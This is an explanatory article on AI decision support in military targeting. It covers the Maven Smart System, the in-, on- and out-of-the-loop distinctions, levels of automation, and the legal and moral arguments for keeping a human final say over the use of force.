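# Human-in-the-Loop AI Decision Support in Military Decision-Making

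## What military decision support systems do

A military decision support system is software that gives analyses, predictions or recommendations to a person, who then decides. The software does not carry out the decision. Armed forces use these systems to pick out vehicles in drone video, combine intelligence reports, schedule supplies and draft plans of attack. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) notes that the United States has the Maven Smart System, Ukraine has Delta, Israel has Gospel and Lavender, and China is experimenting with its own systems.

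A decision support system differs from an autonomous weapon in that a person has to turn its output into action. Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law, made this distinction at a panel that Woodcock (2023) summarized in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, define an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The distinction does not depend on how sophisticated the software is. The same image-recognition model can draw a box around a truck on an analyst's screen or guide a munition to it. Some equipment can also switch to autonomous operation. The Patriot and Aegis air defense systems, which the US military deployed in the 1980s, engage incoming missiles automatically if their operators activate that mode.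 American policy makes the same distinction. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover software that only makes recommendations.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces computerized decision support back to the 1970s, when developers wrote out long decision trees by hand. One of these older programs might calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and it would always give the same answer for the same numbers. Developers train newer systems on large sets of examples instead. Nobody writes down the rule such a system uses to label a shape as a tank, so a user who doubts the label often has no reasoning to inspect.

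### The steps of a decision, and where AI enters

Military writers commonly describe decisions in war with a cycle proposed by the US Air Force colonel John Boyd: observe, orient, decide, act. A force collects information, works out what it means, chooses what to do and does it. The action changes the situation, and the cycle starts again. A side that completes the cycle faster can leave its opponent reacting to a situation that no longer exists, which is much of the reason armed forces want AI. Wood and colleagues place decision support mainly in the first three steps. The software sorts raw intelligence and assembles a picture of the battlefield (observe and orient), then generates and ranks options (decide). It can also help with the last step by formatting and sending orders once a person has approved them.

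Systems that describe a situation carry different risks from systems that propose an action. Gregor Pavlin, a scientist at the defense company Thales, argued at the panel in Woodcock's report that detecting objects in satellite images was the easier task for the systems of 2023, and that people later in the process could still catch a mistake. When a machine selects the action, fewer people can catch an error before it takes effect.

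Planning is the slower and more deliberate form of the cycle. The Lightning Press' *Military Decision-making Process (MDMP)* outlines the US Army's seven-step procedure, based on Army doctrine. A headquarters receives a mission, analyzes it, develops several courses of action, tests each one against the enemy's likely responses, compares them, gets the commander's approval for one and writes the order. A course of action is a candidate plan for achieving the commander's aim, stating which forces do what and when. For a brigade ordered to take a bridge, one course of action might be an assault up the main road at dawn, and another might be a night crossing upstream with a feint on the road.

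AI can now draft military plans. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates several courses of action for a staff to consider. Vendors and officials have also proposed software that estimates a plan's chance of success. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, are much warier of such estimates. Weather follows physical laws and forecasters have excellent data on it, yet they can predict it reliably only about a week ahead. An enemy commander's next move is harder to predict, and some uncertainty will remain however much data the software has.

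Most of the systems in use support targeting. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the steps. Soldiers find possible targets, identify and locate them, filter out those they may not lawfully attack, rank the rest by priority, assign them to firing units and fire. Analysts then assess the damage, and their findings inform the next round of targeting.

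The same work for air strikes follows a 72-hour timetable that dates from the Vietnam War. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examined each stage of the timetable to see where AI could help. Most of the uses they describe are proposals. The Air Force has some AI-enabled planning tools, but they found none that manages the whole cycle.

| Stage | Hours before the flying day | What the staff produces | Where AI could help |
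|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | Direction for air operations | Outside their study |
| Target development | 60 to 36 | A single list of targets in order of priority | Keeping one current list in place of many spreadsheets |
| Weaponeering | 48 to 18, together with allocation | A choice of weapon and aircraft for each target | Gathering the facts; experienced people still have to choose |
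| Allocation | 48 to 18, together with weaponeering | A master plan for all the aircraft | Scheduling, much as parcel companies schedule deliveries |
| Orders | 18 to 12 | The air tasking order, with routes, call signs and refueling | Writing out the details |
| Execution and assessment | From 0 | Flights, then reports of damage | Damage assessment, where Maven already helps |

The manual process also produces errors. Planners have built the target list largely in Excel and PowerPoint, and copies at different headquarters become inconsistent. If one headquarters moves a building to the no-strike list while another works from yesterday's file, aircraft may bomb the building. A fair evaluation would therefore compare an AI system with tired staff using conflicting spreadsheets, not with perfect human judgment.

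### Who takes part and who has authority

Several people work on a target before anyone fires at it. An intelligence analyst examines the images and reports and confirms or rejects the software's labels. A planner matches targets with weapons. A legal adviser advises the commander on whether a proposed attack would comply with the law of war and the orders in force, but does not make the decision. The commander has legal and military authority over it.

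The operator is the person who works directly with the software, and may be an analyst, a planner or a battle manager. The commander is often someone else, who may never see the system's screen. Some commanders hear a summary from their staff, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that several headquarters under three- and four-star officers now hold briefings straight from Maven's display.

"Final say" usually means a person's authority to accept, change or reject a recommendation, with no machine able to reverse the choice. An operator who deletes a false detection uses some of that authority, and a commander who refuses a strike uses more. But the commander chooses from a list that software and operators have already narrowed, and neither the operator nor the commander can rule on a target that the software failed to show.

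Operators can also reject the tool as a whole. During the Army exercises in which Maven took shape, soldiers noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm less accurate and worked with the developers to improve it. Probasco found that on other occasions operators switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall.

### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. In testimony to Congress, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer recalled analysts spending sixteen-hour days watching drone feeds for small anomalies (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). Google worked on the project at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the main industry partner. From 2020, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps turned Maven from an aid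 for intelligence analysts into a targeting system over a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, gives the fullest public description of how the platform works. The system takes in drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces. The version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Before Maven, analysts had to gather this material from systems that could not exchange data, and sometimes from paper printouts. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and the project's founding director, estimated that this left them about 3 percent of their time for analysis.

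The user of a military decision support system sees a map. Image-recognition models search incoming video and pictures and put a yellow box around each object they classify as a possible target. People are supposed to check these labels. The user can select a target and ask what could strike it. The system then proposes and ranks the available aircraft or other weapons, which the user can compare by time to strike, distance and fuel. With large language models, the technology behind chatbots, the user can also ask questions in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and get suggested courses of action.

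The result is a strike request, which the software sends to whoever has the authority to approve it. Once the strike is approved, Maven sends the target data and firing orders directly to the artillery's command system, so nobody has to retype coordinates. It then collects images for the damage assessment. Maven therefore does much more than provide information, and an attack can closely follow a recommendation. It is still decision support because a person has to approve the strike before the order goes out.

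### What the staffing figures measure

Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with about 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many regard it as the most efficient in US military history. This comparison is the best-known figure about Maven. Probasco's research team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one of the exercises.

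The comparison measures how many people a headquarters needs to reach a given level of performance. Probasco does not define "performance", though the general who championed the project judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting, which suggests it means speed and volume. The study gives no rate of mistaken targets for either cell and no figures on civilian harm. It also compares exercises with a real war. Sensors and networks improved a great deal in the twenty years between the two, so the software cannot account for the whole hundredfold difference.

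Later accounts of the result are less precise. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date it to 2022 and write that 20 people did work that had required 2,000, while CSIS places it in the exercises of 2023 and 2024. CSIS adds that Maven can speed up targeting with no loss of analytical rigor, but gives figures only for speed and staffing. Official claims also lack figures on accuracy. Stanley told Congress that Maven and a companion data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and that the time needed to synchronize targeting in the Middle East had fallen from weeks to hours. These may well be different tasks, and he gave no error rate for either. The staffing result is good evidence that Maven removes a great deal of searching, copying and coordinating, but it does not show whether the remaining 20 people choose better or worse targets than the 2,000 did.

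### How widely armed forces use it

Maven had about 20,000 users in May 2025 and about 50,000 in January 2026. By September 2026 the number had passed 100,000, according to a senior Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The official linked the growth to the war with Iran, in which US forces used Maven heavily. By early 2026, every US combatant command (a headquarters that runs American operations in a region or a field such as transport) had licenses. NATO allies also use Maven.

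Adoption of Maven continued to grow through the autumn. Vincent (2026) reported in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that a wider Marine Corps license took effect on October 1, and Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that all of the service's commands and organizations had access. In November, the Coast Guard included Maven in its modernization plans, according to Harper (2026) in *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*. Training has had to catch up with this growth, and the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* describes instructors preparing a standard eight-hour course for operators in early 2026.

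These totals count everyone with access, including many people who have no part in strikes. No published count separates the users who approve targets from those who read a map or track supplies. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* that the platform has replaced as many as ten older data analysis systems.

### The question of the final say

Army leaders hope that units with Maven will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. At that rate, a cell of 20 people would have 72 seconds for each decision, even if every member decided alone and did nothing else. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that leaders who see how fast the software moves information may underestimate how many people and how much time the judgments still need.

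Officials such as Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, promise that people will keep the final say. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," he wrote in March 2026, in a message that also praised AI for turning hours of work into seconds. Both statements can be true, but the promise leaves open what a person's final decision should involve if software finds targets and drafts plans faster than people can. The person might examine every target, choose among finished plans, set the limits within which the software searches, or only be able to stop it.

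## In the loop, on the loop and other ways to divide a decision

A human is in the loop if the system acts only after a person approves. A human is on the loop if the system acts unless a supervisor stops it. If the system acts unsupervised, the human is out of the loop, or "off the loop" in some accounts. When the person does nothing, such as when an operator leaves the screen for a minute, an in-the-loop system waits, while an on-the-loop system keeps acting.

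The terms are older than the debate about autonomous weapons. Automation researchers wrote about "out-of-the-loop performance problems" in the 1990s, for example in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). In 2012, Human Rights Watch used the terms to classify armed robots by how much a person takes part in selecting targets and delivering force. It treated a weapon with a human on the loop as effectively out of the loop if supervision was very limited. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, defines the terms in much the same way. Operators in the loop authorize the release of force after considering specific targets or choosing from a list of them, while operators on the loop may have only a few moments to veto it.

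The Pentagon uses its own terms in its directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. A semi-autonomous weapon can engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its own. In an operator-supervised weapon, a person can step in. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches "semi-autonomous" roughly to in the loop and "operator-supervised" to on the loop. The match is loose because the Pentagon counts supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, as Human Rights Watch and IHRC (2013) pointed out. These definitions are from the directive's 2023 version, which the White House ordered the Pentagon to update in 2026.

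American policy does not require a human in the loop, although officials and commentators often cite such a rule. Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the policy's 2023 revision, describes it in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) as a requirement that "doesn't even exist". Before that revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in the Department of Defense's policy. The department instead requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." American diplomats explained in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances.

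### Why the terms fit advisory software badly

A weapon can act without a person, so it makes sense to ask whether a person must approve its action first. Decision support software always needs a person to act on its output, so every such system has a human in the loop by definition, regardless of how carefully that person works. The directive's term "operator" also fits poorly, because it means a person who operates a platform or weapon system (Human Rights Watch, 2023), and an analyst checking labels on a map operates neither.

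Suppose a brigade's software searches drone video and flags a vehicle as a rocket launcher with 85 percent confidence. If the score is well calibrated, about 85 of every 100 vehicles with that score are launchers. It may be poorly calibrated, especially in weather or terrain missing from the training data. The score also covers only what the vehicle is, not who is standing next to it or whether destroying it is worth a missile.

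Before the operator sees the flag, someone has already decided where the drones would fly, which kinds of vehicle the software would learn to recognize, and how high a score has to be for a box to appear on the map. With a cutoff of 80 percent, the map shows this vehicle but not a real launcher that scored 78.

Bode objects to loop language mainly because it directs attention to the end of a decision and away from earlier work such as preparing the data. A person involved only at the end may provide just the appearance of control. People make the earlier choices too, and Bode favors looking at human involvement over a system's whole life, from research to retirement. But an officer may approve a strike on a vehicle without knowing about the system's cutoff, which an engineer set without knowing about that vehicle.

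Advisory software also has different uses, which Bode classes as descriptive, predictive and prescriptive. A descriptive tool would put the vehicle on the map beside the latest radar reports. A predictive tool might estimate that it will fire within the hour, and a prescriptive one would recommend hitting it with a particular battery. A person is in the loop in all three cases but has far less to work out with the prescriptive tool.

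### Ten levels and four stages

Engineers had a finer scale well before the argument about autonomous weapons began. Sheridan and Verplank studied remote-controlled vehicles with mechanical arms for work on the sea floor in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). An operator on the surface could steer every movement of an arm, or store a sequence for unscrewing a nut and let the computer run it. Their list of ten levels runs from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. The table paraphrases the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000 and adds the nearest loop term.

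| Level | What the computer does | Nearest loop term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | None needed |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one option | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | On the loop only if the person can still stop it |
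| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Out of the loop |

Four of the ten levels count as in the loop. A planner who is given a full list of ways to deal with the launcher is at level 2, and one who is given a single suggestion and an "approve" button is at level 5. Most of the argument about decision support is about differences within this range, which the loop terms do not distinguish. Maven reaches level 5 in one part of the work, because it sends the firing order after a person approves the strike.

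Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the scale's levels more seriously than expected. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that levels of autonomy had been "unproductive" as a scientific basis for planning development. Shneiderman (2020) reports both judgments in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* and objects that a single line from human control to automation wrongly implies that more of one must mean less of the other. A surgical robot, for example, is highly automated and lets a surgeon cut more precisely. Software that steadies and enlarges the drone image would likewise add automation and give the analyst more control over the identification. Shneiderman accepts that some systems, including defensive weapons, leave no time for human control.

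A single number also cannot describe a system that does several jobs. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore split the work into four stages that can each have their own level of automation: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. These correspond closely to observe, orient, decide and act in Boyd's cycle.

For the vehicle in the example, gathering information means pointing a drone at the field and picking out the relevant seconds of video. Analysis produces the label and the 85 percent. Choosing means deciding whether to strike or keep watching, and what to strike with. Carrying out the choice means sending the order and firing. Two headquarters can both have a human in the loop but divide these steps differently. In one, an analyst watches the video, identifies the launcher and picks a weapon, and the software only formats and sends the order.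 In the other, the software finds the vehicle, labels it and proposes a weapon, and an officer presses a button.

"In the loop" therefore usually settles only the last two stages. It guarantees that nobody fires without approval and that a person formally makes the choice. It leaves open who gathers and analyzes the information, and the choice may be only a yes or no to the single option that the software produced. According to *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023), the usual result is that the AI observes and orients, while the person serves mainly as a "safety checkpoint" with little awareness of the situation. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), an engineering framework for power grids, railways and air traffic, applies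 even the term "AI-assisted full human control" to a mode in which AI gathers and combines the information and possibly selects the decision too. Only carrying out the decision belongs entirely to the person.

The stages are also a simplification. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex plants, agree with critics that models built on human information processing may not describe how operators of such systems behave. A targeting cell does not move neatly from one stage to the next. An analyst who doubts the label may ask for another pass by the drone, and so gather information again in the middle of choosing. The stages are still useful for describing what a given tool does, as long as they are not treated as a fixed sequence.

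### Six ways to combine a person and the software

Armed forces can combine human and machine judgment in several ways, and most real systems mix them. The arrangements differ in who decides which question to answer and which options to consider, who can stop the action, and whether a human's silence counts as approval.

| Arrangement | Who frames the problem | Who can stop the action | What silence means |
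|---|---|---|---|
| The AI recommends and a person approves | The software | The approver | Refusal: nothing happens |
| The person judges first, then sees the advice | The person, if the software did not pick the case | The person | No decision: nothing happens |
| The AI checks a human plan | The person | The person; the software can only warn | From the software: no problem found, or no check made |
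| The AI offers several options | The software, by drawing up the list | The person, by rejecting them all | No choice: nothing happens |
| The AI decides routine cases and passes on the rest | Whoever defines "routine" | Nobody, for a routine case; the person, for the rest | Nothing in a routine case, because nobody gets a question; refusal in the rest |
| The AI acts unless vetoed | The software | The supervisor, until time runs out | Consent |

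Maven mostly follows the pattern in which the AI recommends and a person approves. The software puts a box around the vehicle, labels it a launcher with 85 percent confidence, and proposes a rocket battery within range. An officer then decides whether the battery should strike the launcher, whereas an analyst starting from the video would have asked what was parked in the field. If the officer doesn't respond, the strike doesn't go ahead, which protects the driver if the vehicle is a fuel truck. If it is a launcher, the delay may give the crew time to fire and drive away, so an officer who wants more time is under pressure to approve.

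Having the person judge first reverses the order. The analyst watches the clip with no box and no score and records a verdict, such as "probably a truck." The software then reveals its label, and the analyst decides whether to change the answer. Srivastava and colleagues used this order in an online experiment in which participants played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars. They assessed a landing plan for a probe, recorded whether they would go ahead, saw the AI's opinion and then made a final decision. Participants who saw information about the weather and satellites before they saw the plan made better initial and final decisions.

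An independent first judgment is harder to arrange in targeting than it was in the Mars simulation. Nobody can watch all the video, so something has to select the clips. If analysts know that the software sends them only clips of vehicles it has flagged, they know what it found as soon as a clip arrives. A headquarters could mix in clips that the software had not flagged, but reviewing them would take some of the analysts' time.

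When the AI checks a human plan, people frame the decision. An analyst has identified the launcher and a planner has proposed a strike. The software compares the plan with the no-strike list, the positions of friendly troops and its own analysis of the image, and reports a match with the analyst's label at 85 percent confidence. If no warning appears, the planner may conclude that the software checked the building next door and found it was not protected, even though the building was missing from the database. To be useful, the software should list what it has checked.

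Some checkers can also block an action. Shneiderman gives the example of aircraft whose reverse thrusters will not engage until a sensor in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground. A targeting system could similarly block an order to strike a site on the no-strike list. That might be a good safeguard, but the person would no longer have the full final say, because a machine could override the decision to strike.

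Software can offer several options for a person to choose from. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions, a tool that gives operators in an electricity grid's control room a set of plans for relieving overloaded power lines. It searches for plans that are both good and different from one another, and presents the advantages and disadvantages of each. For the vehicle, a similar tool might offer an immediate rocket strike, a smaller bomb from an aircraft forty minutes away, or another half hour of watching. What the list leaves out affects how the officer sees the problem. If all the options are ways of destroying the vehicle, the officer has a choice of weapons but must think of waiting without help. If every option assumes that the vehicle is a launcher, comparing them will not reveal the 15 percent chance that it is not. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest letting operators enter their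 own plans for comparison, which would give them back some control over how the problem is framed.

When the AI decides routine cases, human review depends on where someone sets the boundary. Suppose the software adds vehicles to the target list by itself when its confidence is above 95 percent, dismisses those below 20 percent and sends the rest to an analyst. An analyst would then review a vehicle at 85 percent. If someone lowers the upper limit to 80 percent, perhaps because the analysts have fallen behind, the same vehicle goes onto the list unexamined. A single label for the whole system would be misleading because the person is in the loop for only some cases. Research on power grids, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues review, has produced an AI agent that alerts operators in advance when its confidence in an action is low. Such alerts help with cases the software finds difficult, but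 not with a bus that it labels as a launcher with 97 percent confidence. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, warned that automating a process and leaving the operator responsible for abnormal conditions may expand the problems with human operators instead of removing them.

A system that acts unless vetoed would schedule the strike, start a thirty-second countdown and fire if nobody objected. It would no longer be decision support. Bode notes that people supervising air defense systems may have only seconds. Advisory software can contain a milder version. For example, flagged vehicles might move onto the shared target list after an hour unless an analyst removes them. A commander still has to approve every strike, so the system as a whole keeps a human in the loop. But the commander may assume that an analyst confirmed the vehicle, when the analyst was too busy to check it.

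A change of settings or orders may be enough to move a system from one arrangement to another. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself. Its maker, Anduril, has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call on whether to engage. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) predict that if AI assistance works well, armed forces will push the person into a supervisory role and finally into that of a "killswitch operator." Anduril's description of the Altius shows that a force can also choose to keep more human control than its equipment needs.

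### Hard cases for the definition

An officer might see only a line of text giving the label, the 85 percent and a map reference, with buttons to approve or reject. This passes the test for a human in the loop because nothing happens without the officer. The officer can refuse for good reasons, such as a shortage of rockets or a hospital near that point on the map, but cannot discover that the vehicle is a fire engine with a ladder on its roof. Bode warns that a human in the loop may be "ornamental", which would be true of this officer's role in identifying the vehicle.

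Commanders have long approved attacks without studying the photographs themselves, so not every approver needs to see the raw data. They relied on an analyst who had studied it and whom they could question. If an analyst examined this video and was free to overrule the label, the officer's approval is part of an ordinary division of labor. If nobody examined it, the software alone has determined that there is a launcher, and the officer has decided only that a launcher in that place is worth a strike. "Human in the loop" covers both cases. The second would not meet the requirement of meaningful human control, which is that people have enough understanding, time and power for a decision on force to be theirs in substance.

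Approving 50 targets with one signature also passes the test. Bode's definition allows operators in the loop to choose from a list, but choosing from a list is different from accepting all of it. If each of the 50 vehicles has a well-calibrated score of 85 percent, the officer should expect seven or eight not to be launchers. The chance that all 50 labels are right is about 1 in 3,400 if the errors are independent. A ten-minute review would allow 12 seconds per vehicle. The approval might still be sound if analysts had already examined each vehicle separately and the officer could remove individual entries. Without that earlier work, the officer would be approving the list with little assessment of the individual targets.

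The Pentagon's directive on semi-autonomous weapons does not apply to advisory software, but it offers a partial guide to batches of targets. The directive lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels. Just Security infers that a class as broad as "any armored vehicle" would probably not qualify, but notes that the Pentagon has never set out how tightly bound a group must be. A column of launchers on one road resembles the directive's examples, whereas fifty vehicles scattered across a province with only the software's label in common do not.

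The definition is hardest to apply when a commander approves a rule in advance. The US Navy has long worked this way with Aegis, the ship defense system. According to Feldman and colleagues, a board of officers and senior enlisted crew reviews the coming mission before each deployment and prepares packages of settings for the system's semi-automated and fully automated behavior. The captain can then activate a package. This human work is careful and probably more thoughtful than anything an officer could manage in 12 seconds, but it takes place before anyone knows what will appear on the radar.

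A commander might approve a rule that orders a strike, until midnight, on any vehicle in one valley that the software labels as a rocket launcher with at least 85 percent confidence. If an officer must still approve each strike, the officer is in the loop and the rule serves as guidance. If the order goes straight to an automated launcher, the officer is on the loop while watching and able to stop the strike, and out of the loop otherwise. In this automated case, no person selects the individual vehicle, because the commander approved only the rule. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) similarly describes autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets based on sensor data rather than human inputs.

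An approval given in advance also goes out of date. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that its reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the original approval allows the drones to hunt for individual tanks presumed to have belonged to the formation, or whether the commander would be responsible for an unlawful attack if they did. The rule for the valley would raise the same doubts if refugees started using its road in the evening. A commander can foresee most of the consequences of such a rule if it covers one road for two hours, but not if it runs for a month.

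## Law, command and responsibility as reasons for a human final say

The simplest reason for giving people the final say is that experienced officers may judge better than the software, but this reason would no longer hold if the software became accurate enough. Lawyers, soldiers and philosophers have offered other reasons that would still hold: the law places its duties on people, command authority belongs to people, someone must answer for a wrongful death, and only a moral agent should choose to kill. Some of these arguments require a person to consider each strike, while others require only that people control the rules under which the software works.

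### Duties that fall on people

Three rules of the law of armed conflict govern attacks. Under the rule of distinction, forces may aim only at military objectives and people taking part in the fighting. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precaution requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, including by doing everything feasible to verify a target. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out these rules most fully, addresses much of the duty of precaution to "those who plan or decide upon an attack." The United States never ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's Law of War Manual states that the rules on attacks bind persons, not weapons.

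The legal argument for a human final say has three premises: someone must judge whether an attack is lawful, only a person can owe that duty, and a person cannot fulfil it by handing the judgment to something that has no duties. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes the law of armed conflict, accepts all three. In its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, the ICRC holds that people must make legal determinations and cannot transfer responsibility for them to a computer program. It does not object to software that informs those determinations, but it considers that relying on a single system's output to decide that an object is a lawful target is unlikely to satisfy the duty to assess all available information.

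Proportionality shows why the third premise is plausible. Suppose the vehicle on the officer's screen really is a rocket launcher, and the software estimates that striking it would kill two civilians in a nearby house. Whether two deaths are excessive depends on the military advantage of the strike. That advantage is large if the launcher is about to fire on a crowded base, and small if it has run out of rockets and the front has moved on. The law doesn't specify how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify. An engineer could program a number, but then the engineer, or the official who approved it, would have made the legal judgment without knowing the circumstances of this strike.

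The best objection is that people can have a duty without having to perform it at the last moment. A commander might fulfil it beforehand by testing a system thoroughly, learning its error rate, restricting it to one empty valley and setting a limit on expected civilian harm. The treaty's wording covers those who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it.

But facts can change after planning, and the protocol also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Software could watch for some of these changes, such as a bus entering the road, but it would miss any that nobody had thought to describe to it. The legal argument for a human final say is therefore strongest for proportionality and for attacks in places where civilians come and go. It is weaker for identifying the vehicle,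 because that is a question of fact, and the law calls for attackers to use the best information they can get.

### Authority that passes from person to person

Officers receive military authority through a series of delegations. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on military and intelligence uses of AI, defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control toward a lawful objective. A superior gives a subordinate a mission and limits, and can later demand an explanation, relieve the subordinate or start disciplinary proceedings. A superior can also give software a task and limits, but software cannot accept a duty or face a court-martial. On this argument, someone in the chain of command should make any decision to use force, however good the software's advice may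 be.

International criminal law relies on the same structure. Commanders can be guilty when their subordinates commit war crimes, if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Software commits no crimes and is not a subordinate in this sense, so the doctrine does not apply when its recommendation proves wrong. Any guilt has to come from the commander's own conduct in choosing the system, setting it up, approving its output or ignoring signs that it was failing.

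This argument supports giving the final say to the commander rather than the operator. An analyst who deletes a target because the label looks wrong is doing the job the commander assigned, but one who deletes it because they disagree with the commander's priorities is interfering with command. The commander's orders bind the analyst, while the software's recommendations do not, because they have no authority of their own.

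Commanders already delegate to machines in one sense, as when a ship's captain activates a package of settings for the Aegis defense system. If software follows the commander's rule more faithfully than a tired lieutenant would, then removing the lieutenant's veto gives the commander more control. Defenders of the veto can answer that subordinates do more than apply rules. A lieutenant who knows that the commander wanted a launcher destroyed to protect a convoy will see that the strike is pointless once the convoy has turned back. That is a good reason to keep people who understand the commander's purpose close to the decision, but it doesn't show that each of them needs a veto.

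In "Minotaurs, Not Centaurs," a 2023 article in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*, the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke expect AI to direct the humans in many future human-machine teams. They compare these teams to minotaurs, in contrast to the centaur that military writers often picture, with a human head directing a mechanical body. Anyone who relies only on the argument from command would have to reject an AI-directed team even if it won its battles with fewer deaths on both sides.

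### Answering for a wrongful death

Sparrow had earlier made the best-known argument about responsibility in "Killer Robots," a 2007 article about weapons that choose their own targets. He starts from the premise that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, then asks who that would be when such a weapon kills civilians who should have been safe. Blaming the programmers would be unfair if they warned that the weapon would sometimes make unpredictable choices. The commander accepted that risk, but blaming the commander is less fair the less their orders determined the target. Punishing the machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that nobody can fairly be held responsible, so using the weapon is wrong. He compares it to using child soldiers, who act too independently for their officers to control them fully but are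 too young to bear the responsibility themselves.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller replied in 2016 by comparing weapons to bridges. Engineers build bridges to a tolerable risk of failure, so a bridge may collapse in a rare storm even though nobody was negligent. A government could likewise set a tolerable rate of wrongful killing for a weapon. The weapon's makers would be to blame if it exceeded that rate, and officials would be to blame if they had set the rate too high. Deaths within a defensible rate would be tragic, but the lack of a culprit would not make the weapon's use unjust. Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that commanders can have enough control over a weapon's behavior to be responsible for what it does, even if they don't select each target.

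Himmelreich's point seems right for a narrow task in a known place but less convincing as the task becomes broader. The bridge analogy also has a weakness, because people who cross a bridge benefit from it and have some influence, directly or through representatives, over building standards, while civilians under an enemy's drones have no such benefit and no say in the acceptable rate. Sparrow's conclusion still doesn't follow, since soldiers with rifles also kill civilians through honest mistakes for which nobody deserves punishment. But this weakness in the analogy does suggest that the people who set the rate owe the civilians under the drones a public justification.

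An officer who approves a strike recommended by decision support software can fairly be blamed for a mistake only if the officer could have discovered it. That is impossible for an officer who sees only a label and a score, so a named officer's approval does not always settle who is responsible.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's cases, the nearest human absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organization behind it. One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A light in the control room went out when the system signaled a valve to close. The operators took this to mean it had closed, but it was stuck open and the reactor was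 losing coolant. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators.

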